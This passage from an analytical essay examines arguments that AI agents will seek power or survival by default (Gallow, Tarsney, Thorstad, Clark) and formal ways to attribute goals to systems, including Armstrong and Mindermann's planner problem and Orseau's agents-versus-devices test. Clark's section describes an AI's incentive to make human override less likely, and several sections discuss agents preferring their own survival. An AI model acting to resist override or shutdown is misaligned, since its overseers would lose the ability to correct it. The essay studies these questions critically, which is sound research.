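where P(w) is the probability that the act leads to world w. This is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for one that leads to either of two worlds with equal probability. The certain act is more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the resulting probabilities are about 38, 33 and 29 percent. He sees no reason to think that gaining resources generally leaves less to chance, and a mind that improves itself may find its own later choices harder to predict.

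Another bias favors keeping one's current desires. Suppose the agent can keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose a. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever it prefers of "keep and a" and "keep and b". If it changes them, it gets "change and a". This choice has the same structure as the robot's fork. If the values of these three outcomes come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

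The bias toward having more choices later, seen in the prize example, is not the same as a bias toward survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. If there are at most five rounds, the agent has six plans, because it can plan to play any number of rounds from zero to five. Only one plan avoids playing altogether, so an agent that is equally likely to adopt any of them will play in the first round five times out of six.

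Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, apart from these biases, and that the biases don't show that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence. He also points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

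Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He defines an agent's power by the set of lotteries over outcomes that it could bring about. He considers agents whose utility functions are drawn at random, with no outcome favored in advance, no region of possible utilities ruled out, and no chance of indifference between all outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the first position. If the first position expands the set of lotteries in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it.

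Tarsney uses this to support the claim that most agents would want to survive. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and a living agent could presumably get the same one by doing nothing. He admits that this is somewhat idealized. The argument also requires outcomes to be defined without reference to whether the agent was alive, because otherwise a living agent couldn't reproduce the outcome of being dead by doing nothing.

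Much of the disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney is about whether outcomes should include what the agent did. Gallow thinks they should, because an AI that wants to calculate digits of π might mind having to stop to take over the world. Tarsney allows different acts to lead to the same outcome, so an act that makes more lotteries available has an advantage.

Tarsney does consider agents that care about their own actions. He suggests that, if we know nothing about such an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. Suppose the robot at the fork adds a random liking for "left" or "right" to the utility of the outcome. The liking is equally likely to favor either direction, so the robot is still more likely to go right. But the stronger the liking is compared with the robot's interest in outcomes, the closer the odds get to even.

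He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Boost one outcome |
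|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants the best chance of its favorite outcome. Without knowing which kind is more common, we can't say which option most agents would choose. Tarsney thinks the prediction that an AI will seek power is more useful if the AI has a good chance of gaining almost complete control over what happens, since that would appeal to nearly any expected utility maximizer. The prediction may be of little use where many agents hold one another in check and seeking power is risky.

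### Why the number of outcomes might not matter

Thorstad questions whether we can judge how likely goals are by counting them. He imagines replacing the off state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave. In each state, the agent performs a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' result implies that entering it tends to be optimal.

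If we replace x in the fork example with three dream states, the robot has five possible outcomes, and three-fifths of the rankings now favor going left. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but that would imply that a designer could make an AI safe by giving it the option of entering a Dreamland. Or they could reply that an intelligent agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad finds that reply reasonable, but it abandons the assumption that every relabeling is equally likely. It also brings back the problem of fine individuation, since splitting one outcome into three changes the count without changing anything the agent is likely to care about.

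In his other example, he himself could help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four outcomes, one of the crimes has the highest value. But his upbringing didn't assign values to outcomes at random, so he isn't lucky to have avoided a life of crime, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

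This is a strong objection to treating all relabelings as equally likely, though it doesn't show that training an AI works like raising a child. Thorstad argues that broad training makes serious mistakes about goals less likely. As evidence, he told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it can recognize what is wrong with the plan, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an AI would act when pursuing a goal of its own.

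Thorstad also distinguishes seeking some power from seeking enough to disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. An agent could seek POWER in Turner and colleagues' sense to save whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

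### Restricting the goals directly

Some arguments avoid counting by assuming more about what the agent wants or the world it lives in. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved an earlier theorem of this kind. As Tarsney describes their model, the agent divides its resources among separate regions of the world, and this division determines what happens in each region and what resources the agent has next. The conclusion that such an agent will want more resources requires the assumption that it can use them to raise its utility. The twitching robot doesn't meet this assumption, since a second battery or a ton of copper would add nothing to its indicator utility.

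Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, claims to derive an incentive to weaken human control without assuming any distribution over goals. Suppose an agent needs time to achieve its goal, and people might override it before it finishes. If an override would reduce its utility by 50 units and has a 10 percent chance of happening, the agent expects to lose 5 units. It therefore has a reason to make an override less likely, provided that doing so saves more utility than it uses up. Clark assumes that the agent regards its goal as settled, that the goal doesn't depend on the welfare of the people who could override it, and that the agent sees no value in being corrected.

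These assumptions exclude many utility functions. Being unplugged would be a loss to a robot that wanted to twitch for as long as possible, but not to the twitching robot. Clark therefore replaces a claim about most goals with a claim about a certain kind of goal, and we would still need to know how often AI systems have goals of that kind. He concedes that people dispute whether systems meet his conditions, and that we can't predict what a system will do from an incentive of unknown strength.

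The vacuity objection defeats any attempt to derive power-seeking from utility maximization alone. An argument can still succeed if it specifies the outcomes and gives reasons to expect some goals more than others. For the robot in the corridor, those reasons would have to come from whether it encountered off switches in training, what it learned about them, and how robots trained the same way behave in new corridors.

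## Why a simple utility function is not enough

We could exclude trick utility functions by saying that a system has a goal only if a simple utility function, meaning one with a short description, fits its behavior. "Reach the lit room" takes four words, while an indicator utility for the agent whose actions someone picked at random is as long as the table of those actions.

The standard measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity of an object x in a programming language L, written K_L(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in L that outputs a full description of x. A list of 1,000 alternating twitches and pauses has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A list of 1,000 coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about 1,000. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such lists and fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so programs that short can print fewer than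 one list in 1,000.

Used alone, the rule fails because the simplest utility function is a constant, which every policy maximizes. The rule must also require that the goal distinguish the behavior from alternatives, for instance by making it uniquely optimal. The twitching robot still passes this stricter rule, because the utility function "−1 for anything other than a twitch" is very short.

If a utility function makes one policy uniquely optimal, a short program can recover that policy from descriptions of the utility function and the environment by searching all policies for the best one. Another short program can turn the policy into its indicator utility. So, given the environment, the indicator utility can't be much longer than the shortest utility function that makes the same policy uniquely optimal.

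For example, a table of the best chess move in every position would be astronomically long, but a program that contains the rules and searches every continuation is short. The program would take impossibly long to run, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time. "Win" and "make the moves this program outputs" therefore differ in complexity by only a few bits.

### Separating the goal from the planning

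Nobody plays perfect chess, so the goal of winning doesn't single out any real person's moves. To say that someone pursues a goal badly, we need something that turns the goal into flawed behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this a *planner*. It is a procedure p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, and it includes whatever the person overlooks or gets wrong. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a person's policy if

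p(R) = π

The observer in their model already knows the whole policy and wants to work out p and R.

Suppose Anna plays chess every week and nearly always loses. The natural explanation is that she wants to win but overlooks what her opponent's bishops can do. In this explanation, her reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and her planner looks several moves ahead but ignores those bishops.

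Anna's policy doesn't fit the explanation that she is good at trying to lose, although her results do. When her opponent leaves a queen undefended, she takes it, and a competent player who only wanted to lose would leave it alone.

But we can change the planner as well as the goal. Let −p be the planner that takes any goal and applies p to the opposite goal, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

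On this account, Anna wants to lose, but she always plans for the opposite of her goals and overlooks bishops when she plans. This predicts the same move as the natural explanation in every position.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three more pairs, which they call degenerate. The first uses an *indifferent* planner, p_π, which returns π whatever reward we give it, so we can set the reward to 0. The second combines R_π, the indicator utility of π, with a *greedy* planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third negates both the planner and the reward of the second.

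| What Anna wants | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Looks ahead, but overlooks bishops |
| To lose | Looks ahead for the opposite of what she wants, but overlooks bishops |
| Nothing | Has a fixed move for each position, whatever she wants |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Picks the move with the most immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | Picks the move with the least immediate reward |

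We therefore face the constant reward and the indicator utility again, each now paired with a planner. The problem is also worse than the original objection, which was that any behavior maximizes *some* utility function. If we can choose the planner freely, any behavior is compatible with *every* utility function, because the indifferent planner would make Anna's moves even if her only desire were to knock over the board.

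In terms of probability, the chance of a policy given a goal is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. Until we say which planners are likely, this has no value, so "she wants to win" predicts nothing.

### How simplicity ranks the pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann then ask whether choosing the simplest compatible pair would help. Suppose the shortest program that outputs a pair compatible with Anna's policy π is 10,000 bits long. We can add instructions that apply that pair's planner to its reward, which gives π, and then output a planner that always returns π, together with a reward of 0. If those instructions take 100 bits, the pair in which Anna wants nothing has a complexity of at most 10,100 bits. Similar instructions produce the other two degenerate pairs.

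In general, all three are within a constant c of the complexity of the shortest possible pair, where c is the most that these operations can add. Changing the signs of a pair also adds at most c. Changing them again restores the original pair, so the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Counting running time as well as length could penalize R_π, because a program for it has to run Anna's whole policy to score a single move. But the indifferent planner with a reward of 0 takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity favors the reward of 0, and limiting only the planner's complexity favors the greedy planner. If we require the planner and reward to be equally complex, we can meet the requirement with a planner that is indifferent in some positions and greedy in the rest.

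None of this proves that the degenerate pairs are *shorter* than the natural one. If "wants to win, overlooks bishops" were itself the shortest pair, simplicity would select it, and perhaps decisively. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so a lead of 100 bits would be overwhelming. (A lead of two or three bits over the sign-flipped pair would not be.)

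Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a second claim, that the pair we would judge correct for a real person is well above the minimum complexity. They label this a conjecture. Their best argument for it concerns *regret*, which is how much more reward a person could expect by acting optimally than by acting as they do. If Anna wants to win, her pair implies how much expected reward she loses with each oversight. The pairs in which she wants nothing, or wants to make exactly the moves she makes, imply that she never loses any, so they lack the detailed information about her mistakes that the first pair contains.

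For a person, that record would be enormous. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant information, the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A correct planner would have to get the size of this effect right for each person and each product, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that judgments about what counts as a mistake differ between people and between cultures, and that a person may change their mind after hearing an argument. So a particular pair also contains information about whoever is judging. Finally, they argue that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

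*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) illustrates the extra information with someone bidding for milk or dark chocolate. The seller describes the milk chocolate as "sweet" and the dark as "sour", and the auction gives bidders a reason to bid exactly what the chocolate is worth to them. If the person bids $5 for the milk chocolate and $3 for the dark, they might prefer milk chocolate, or the word "sweet" might have raised their bid. The bids fit either explanation, but describing the person's preferences and biases requires choosing between them.

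It doesn't follow that the account with more information has a longer description. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) states the information argument as an inequality

H(R, p) > H(π)

where H is entropy, here a measure of how uncertain we are. We are more uncertain about the pair than about the policy, because several pairs produce the same policy. But the shortest program for Anna's moves might still work by representing a win, looking ahead and skipping the bishops. In that case the natural pair would come almost free with the policy, however much else it implied. This is quite plausible for Anna, because I made her simple, and much less so for a real person. The conjecture is reasonable, but the arguments for it mostly show that the correct pair is complicated, when the question is whether it is more complicated than the alternatives.

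The same trick works in physics. We could replace the laws and initial conditions with an empty initial state and a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that such rivals are harmless there, because if a competitor to general relativity makes exactly the same predictions in every case, we can use either one. The sign-flipped account of Anna is also harmless if we only want to predict her moves. But the choice of account matters a great deal if we want to help her, because under one we should teach her about bishops and under the other we should show her how to lose faster.

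### When the programming language changes the answer

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language. If a program written in language L can translate programs from language M, then

K_L(x) ≤ K_M(x) + c

where c is the length of the translator. The constant is the same for every x, but it can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann note that someone could design a language in which the correct pair is the single symbol "0" and every other pair is extremely long. They set such languages aside by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which the operations that build the degenerate pairs are short, and they acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

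The choice of language can change which of two candidates has the shorter description only if the translators between languages are long enough to make up the difference in length. Suppose one robot moves toward the light and another follows a table of a million random actions. The first robot's policy is shorter by about a million bits, so a translator of 50,000 bits can't make it the longer one.

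The gap between Anna's two accounts is tiny by comparison. Suppose the minus signs add 10 bits and each bit halves the probability. Then wanting to win is about 1,000 times as probable as wanting to lose. But in a language whose built-in search command returns the option with the *lowest* score, the account in which she wants to win may be the one that needs extra symbols. Such a language wouldn't be strange, since engineers often write programs that minimize a score.

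More evidence about Anna's moves wouldn't help us choose between the two accounts. Normally, a bad hypothesis needs more and more exceptions as data accumulate, so it grows more complex relative to a better one until the difference exceeds any fixed constant. But both accounts already fit every position, so neither will need exceptions. To choose between them by simplicity, we would need a reason to prefer one language, such as some philosophers' view that certain properties are more natural than others.

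### Adding assumptions about the planner

People often agree when they judge each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody could learn them from observed behavior alone.

The most obvious assumption to add is that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's shorter presentation of the result, suggests requiring a simple reward and a planner that pursues it effectively. This excludes the account in which Anna plans for the opposite of her goal. But the commenter also noticed that the rule tends to pick out simple means instead of ends. Anna captures many pieces but loses most of her games, so by this rule she probably wants to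 capture pieces rather than to win.

Another commenter argued that ordinary examples rule out the strange goals. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which is enough to reject a reward function on which he wanted to stab himself. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but replied that there are many more, and that someone who keeps adding examples until only the right reward function remains has specified it by hand. The commenter wasn't convinced that it would take so many examples. They agreed that a few obvious constraints exclude the degenerate pairs, but left open whether the remaining pairs are good enough to act on.

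*Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that if an AI already understood human concepts, we might be able to take a shortcut and tell it to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. The instruction would be short, but most of the information would have to come from the research and the AI's understanding of it.

Even if we know the planner completely, we can't always determine the goal, because the one free number per state that Cao and colleagues found can remain. Inferring the planner from a known goal can be easier. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a serving player whose reward is plausibly 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. If we take that reward as known and make some assumptions about the form of the player's beliefs, we can estimate those beliefs from the player's choices.

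### Looking inside

Evidence from inside a system might let us tell apart explanations that fit its behavior equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a full house. Bob, who has been betting very confidently, can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because he seems so confident.

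If we could read her algorithm, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards, then calls when that chance is above one half. Or it might estimate the chance from Bob's behavior and call when it is below one half. The first algorithm would suggest that she wants money, and the second that she wants Bob. But this interpretation depends on knowing that a variable called "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning, which is much harder to establish in a brain than in a program with clearly labeled variables.

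Sometimes we can't determine what an agent wants even when we know its full algorithm. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an observer presses a switch, then presses a second button until the observer presses the switch again. Its algorithm fits three different descriptions. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button and the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery might. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and the switch frees it from an obligation. Or the switch might change what it wants.

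People's statements about their goals are evidence too, but Anna's remark that she was trying to win is also part of her behavior, so an account on which she wants to lose can include a tendency to say the opposite of what she wants. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests assuming that what people say and do should mostly agree. This is another normative assumption, though hardly controversial.

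A commenter there doubted that the sign-flipped account describes a different person. The commenter wouldn't expect any relevant difference between a business owner who maximized profit and one who did their best to fail at making negative profit. On this view, saying that Anna "wants to lose" and "plans for the opposite" is just a confusing way of saying that she wants to win, and we should reject the account because of what "want" means. That seems right for the sign flip, but it doesn't help us decide whether a particular blunder was a mistake or something Anna enjoyed.

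### One planner for many goals

An explanation of Anna's chess should also work when she wants something else. If we offer her $100 to lose and she gives away her queen on the fifth move, her planner responds to goals. Because the indifferent planner ignores goals, we would have to give it a new set of moves for each offer.

This test does not rule out the sign-flipped planner, which predicts that Anna will throw the game if she wants *less* money. We could rule it out by assuming that she wants the $100, since it would then predict that she turns down the offer. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) makes the same point about an observer who watches someone perform many tasks. Even if the person plans in the same way every time, the observer could conclude that they are minimizing the opposite reward in all of the tasks. Shah and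 colleagues therefore assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what they want in some of the tasks.

Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had a positive or negative reward. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were shortsighted, overconfident or biased in other ways. The researchers used a neural network to try to infer both how the agents planned and what their rewards were. To score the result, they gave the inferred rewards to an optimal planner and measured how much of the maximum true reward the planner earned.

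| What the network started with | Share of maximum reward, averaged over all agents | Correct predictions of an optimal agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption about rationality | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Training to imitate optimal agents | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| 7,000 examples with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |

The predictions in the last column are for new grids with the same rewards but different walls. The network that started with no assumption predicted the agent's actions best but was almost useless for finding out what the agent wanted. These are simple simulations, and a better network might do better on both measures. Still, they show that the problem isn't limited to pairs invented to prove a theorem, because a method that looks only for a good fit can arrive at a bad goal in ordinary use.

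A comment on *reward learning summary* proposes a way to favor planners that do well on many goals. We give a planner random reward functions, with simpler ones more likely, and measure the average reward it earns. We then treat planners with higher averages as more probable, on the grounds that agents that are good at achieving their goals are more likely to exist.

This score penalizes the sign-flipped planner, which would do terribly on most goals, and the indifferent planner, which would do well only by luck. But the highest score goes to a perfect planner, which fits Anna's policy if she wants to make exactly the moves she makes. To avoid that conclusion, we have to penalize long reward functions as well as bad planners, and decide how much extra length in the goal to accept for one fewer planning mistake. One way to set that rate is to score the goal and the planner together by how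 much they shorten the record of her moves.

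## Goals as a short description of behavior

Suppose we have to send someone a full record of what a system does, using as few bits as possible. We could describe the behavior directly. Or we could send a goal, a planner and a list of the moves that the planner gets wrong. One proposal is to attribute a goal to the system only if the message containing the goal is shorter:

bits(planner) + bits(goal) + bits(errors) < bits(shortest description without a goal)

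The left side is a *two-part description length*. *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)* describes choosing the model that minimizes the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded using that model. If the model gives a move probability P, an efficient code uses about −log₂ P bits for it. A move with a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits, and a move that the model is certain of takes none. The page expresses some reservations about the method, partly because someone has to choose the code for the models, which raises the same problem as choosing a programming language.

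Neither of the standard trick utility functions shortens the message. A constant utility function is very short but predicts nothing, so every move has to be listed as an error. An indicator utility function leaves no errors to list, but it is about as long as the behavior itself.

*Goals and short descriptions* points out that most lookup tables are incompressible, while we can describe a policy learned by reinforcement learning briefly, by giving its training algorithm and reward function. But a short description isn't enough to make behavior goal-directed, as the twitching robot shows. The description also has to be short because it refers to the goal.

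### Printing "it twitches again"

Fernandez proposed a version of this test in his reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He imagines sending someone a Python program that predicts the twitching robot's behavior. One such program just prints "it twitches again" over and over. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of each possible twitch, and picks the twitch that the robot's utility function ranks highest. The second program is longer and predicts no better. If the twitches follow a complicated pattern, the printing program has to be longer too, but Fernandez expects it to remain the shorter of the two as long as the pattern comes from the robot's mechanism.

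Fernandez also describes a test based on effort instead of length. You could predict a chess program by working through its source code by hand, but it is much quicker to ask what you would do in its position if you wanted to win, and this would be worth doing even if you were wrong more often. He concludes that a system *seems* goal-directed to you if treating it as an expected utility maximizer is your best way of predicting it, and that it *is* goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it also treats it that way, give or take a constant that depends on the programming language.

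Shah replied that this proves too much if we use it to argue that AI is dangerous. Many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Otherwise Shah saw no conflict with his essay, since he had wanted people to base their arguments on goal-directedness instead of utility maximization. Fernandez answered that his definition is also meant to count a mouse's behavior as goal-directed, and that the definition would fail if it implied that mice are dangerous. He thought a system is more dangerous when the optimizer that best models it is more powerful.

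The laptop example is a problem only for the test based on effort, because the length of the shortest program that predicts the laptop's behavior doesn't depend on how much its owner knows about computers.

Another commenter raised a more practical objection. To find out whether an AI is best modeled as an expected utility maximizer, we would have to work out its behavior and compare it with what many different maximizers would do. By then we could probably see directly whether it was going to deceive us. That seems right if we already know everything the AI would do, but a short description is more useful when we know only part of its behavior and want to predict the rest.

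### Dennett's bar codes

The idea of judging a description by its length goes back at least to *Real Patterns* (1991), where Dennett asks when a pattern is real or only apparent. He uses six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed five black bars in every picture, with a different amount of random noise each time. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If 1 percent of the dots are wrong, we can describe the bars and then list the nine exceptions, which takes about 70 bits. If 25 percent are wrong, the list takes about 725 bits, so describing the bars still helps. If half are wrong, the list takes about 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing.

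Dennett says that a pattern exists in some data if there is a way to describe the data that is shorter than listing it point by point, whether or not anyone can find that description. If we translated a noisy picture of bars into hexadecimal digits, nobody would notice the bars, but they would still be there. On this view, a goal can be a real pattern in a system's behavior even if some observers miss it.

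He also considers cheating by naming the six pictures A to F and sending a single letter. But a system of names that covers every possible picture needs names as long as the pictures. The same goes for the utility function that gives 1 to "whatever the robot does". Fernandez notes that this phrase hides all of the complexity.

A goal can be worth mentioning even if it doesn't predict any move with certainty. Dennett says treating a chess player as someone who wants to win usually eliminates only about 90 percent of the legal moves. If the remaining moves are equally likely, describing each move takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, fewer bits, which saves about 133 bits over 40 moves.

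### A maze in bits

Suppose a robot is in a maze of 100 cells and can take one of four actions in each. Specifying one action takes 2 bits, so a table of the robot's whole policy takes 200 bits. Now suppose the robot always takes the shortest route to one particular cell, and there is only one shortest route from each starting cell. If the receiver knows where the walls are, we can instead send the goal cell, which takes log₂ 100 or about 7 bits, and a planner that finds shortest routes, which takes, say, 120 bits. The total is about 127 bits, so describing the policy by its goal saves about 73 bits.

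Very few policies would pass this test. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible tables but fewer than 2¹²⁸ messages of 127 bits or less, so fewer than one policy in 2⁷² has a description this short, in any code we choose beforehand. Knowing that 127 bits are enough to describe a policy therefore rules out nearly all the possibilities, whereas knowing that it maximizes some utility function rules out none, since every policy does.

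The saving is much larger if the same planner works for many goals. Suppose we put the robot in ten mazes, with the goal in a different place each time. The tables take 2,000 bits, while ten goals and one planner take about 66 + 120 = 186 bits.

| Behavior | Without a goal | With a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes in one maze | 200 bits | 127 bits |
| Shortest routes in ten mazes | 2,000 bits | 186 bits |
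| Always twitching | 10 bits | 130 bits |

The rule "always twitch" describes the twitching robot in perhaps 10 bits. A utility function that favors twitching takes about as many, plus the bits for the planner. Any planner makes the message longer, even a simpler one that just picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a probability. It describes a system either as a *device*, by stating directly how it responds to its inputs, or as an *agent*, by stating what it optimizes. Any system can be described either way, but one description may be much better. For example, if we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola.

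They give each device hypothesis a prior weight and combine the hypotheses' predictions into a mixture, M_d. They do the same for agents to get M_g. An agent hypothesis consists of a goal and an error rate ε. At each step, the agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε, and one of the other actions otherwise. If the two mixtures start out equally likely, then by Bayes' rule

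P(agent | behavior) = M_g(behavior) / [M_g(behavior) + M_d(behavior)]

Every bit by which the agent mixture shortens the record, compared with the device mixture, doubles the odds that the system is an agent.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. The agent mixture had four goals, one for each balloon. Each device's moves depended only on what was in front of the triangle and the direction of its last move. That makes 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, deterministic devices. The researchers steered the triangle themselves and calculated how well each mixture predicted its path. The table gives their results converted to bits.

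| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 26 | 54 | 0.00 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 | 1.00 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 | 1.00 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 | 0.00 |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 93 | 44 | 1.00 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | 0.08 |

The 44-bit agent description of the triangle that changed its target uses agents that can switch goals. With agents that can't, the agent description takes 133 bits, which is longer than the device description.

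The last row shows a limitation of the method, which compares only two descriptions. The method gives a 92 percent probability that the randomly moving triangle is a device because the device description is slightly shorter than the goal description. But listing the 100 moves takes 200 bits, which is less than either description needs, because the moves have no pattern for a goal or a mechanism to capture.

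The wall-following result is also weaker than it looks. Orseau and colleagues say that a simple reaction explains this triangle's behavior better than a goal of avoiding walls. But their experiment didn't test that goal, because the only goals their agents could have were about balloons. The goal of avoiding walls might well have lost anyway, because there are many ways to avoid walls and the goal doesn't determine which one the triangle will choose.

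In a 2021 forum review, the reviewer called the paper a great first step but objected that the experiments work only because someone picked the four goals by hand. If every reward function were available, the reviewer argued, a constant reward would always be the best predictor, because every action is optimal under it. This would be a good objection if the test checked only whether the behavior was optimal, but Orseau and colleagues divide the probability equally among the best actions. If all four directions are equally good, each gets a probability of 1/4, so describing the behavior with a constant reward takes 2 bits per move, no fewer than listing the moves.

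The reviewer's complaint about errors is harder to answer. An average chess player has no chance against a grandmaster but is obviously trying to win. Her mistakes come from false beliefs and limited foresight, and they look nothing like those of an optimal player who occasionally moves at random. An error rate can't capture this difference, so the method will underestimate the agency of some people who pursue a goal badly.

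### When the direct description contains a planner

Allowing every device that a computer could run creates another difficulty. A program that contains a planner and a goal is itself a device, since it takes in observations and returns actions. So the shortest device description can be at most a planner's length longer than the shortest agent description. In the ten mazes, the "direct" description could be the same 186-bit program, and the saving of more than 1,800 bits would disappear.

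Orseau and colleagues suggest using a *speed prior* for devices, which makes programs less probable if they take a long time to run. This penalizes a device that has to search for routes. But their framework doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning, so now everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of the goal twice. The forum reviewer found this ad hoc, and it does seem arbitrary, since it penalizes ordinary goals as well as contrived ones.

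Fernandez's wording suggests a better response. He asks whether the shortest program *works by* treating the system as a maximizer. In the ten mazes, the shortest program probably names one cell for each maze and searches for the shortest route to it. The numbers that name these cells would do everything we wanted goals to do, even if someone insisted that they aren't goals. This response requires us to interpret the program, and as with Alice's poker algorithm, it may not be obvious what its variables represent.

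### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Shah's essay, proposed a measure that doesn't compare two kinds of description. It asks how long a program has to be to do as well as the system does. Let K be Kolmogorov complexity, U a utility function, and ζ the agent's prior over environments. Let ζ₀ be a standard prior that favors environments with short programs. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are some U and ζ such that

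K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g

for every policy π′ that gets at least as much expected utility as π under ζ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is a charge for holding unusual beliefs. A high g means that the goal and beliefs are short, but any policy that achieves as much is long.

This deals with both trick utility functions. Under a constant utility, every policy does as well as π, including "always go north", so the left side is tiny. Under the indicator utility, a policy has to copy π to do as well, so the left side is about K(π). But K(U) is about as large, so g is close to 0.

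A commenter asked how a policy could ever be much longer than the utility function it maximizes, given that a short program can search for the best policy. In the maze, the goal takes 7 bits and the planner 120, so if we ignore the term for beliefs, g can't be much more than 120. Kosoy gives two answers. If the agent starts from ζ₀, which no computer can calculate exactly, there may be no program that matches the ideal policy, in which case g is infinite. For ordinary machines, she replaces K with a measure that also counts the time and memory needed to prepare the policy and to run it. She takes the logarithm of the time, so searching through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much to the measure as writing down n bits. A short program can therefore still score high if it takes an extremely long time to run.

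Kosoy says that nobody can cheat by writing the policy into the prior, but her formula doesn't seem to guarantee this. Under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, the agent expects to get nothing if it ever departs from π. With ε at 0.01, about 1 percent of the weight stays on the agent's ordinary beliefs. If those are ζ₀, then D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) is at most log₂ 101, about 6.7 bits, however complicated π is. So a long table of random actions could get a high score from a simple utility function and a dogmatic prior, as long as it earns a reasonable reward under ordinary beliefs.

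Her measure also depends more on success than on effort. If a chess player loses every game, a program that makes the first legal move it finds does just as well, so the player's g for the goal of winning is about 0. Attributing that goal could still shorten the record of the player's moves if the player captures undefended pieces and protects the king.

### Attributing beliefs along with the goal

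McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show what happens if we attribute beliefs and goals to a system without considering how long they take to describe. They combine the two in a *teleo-environment*, which consists of the world the system supposedly takes itself to be in and a success signal that the system can't see. We may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if its policy maximizes the probability of at least one success.

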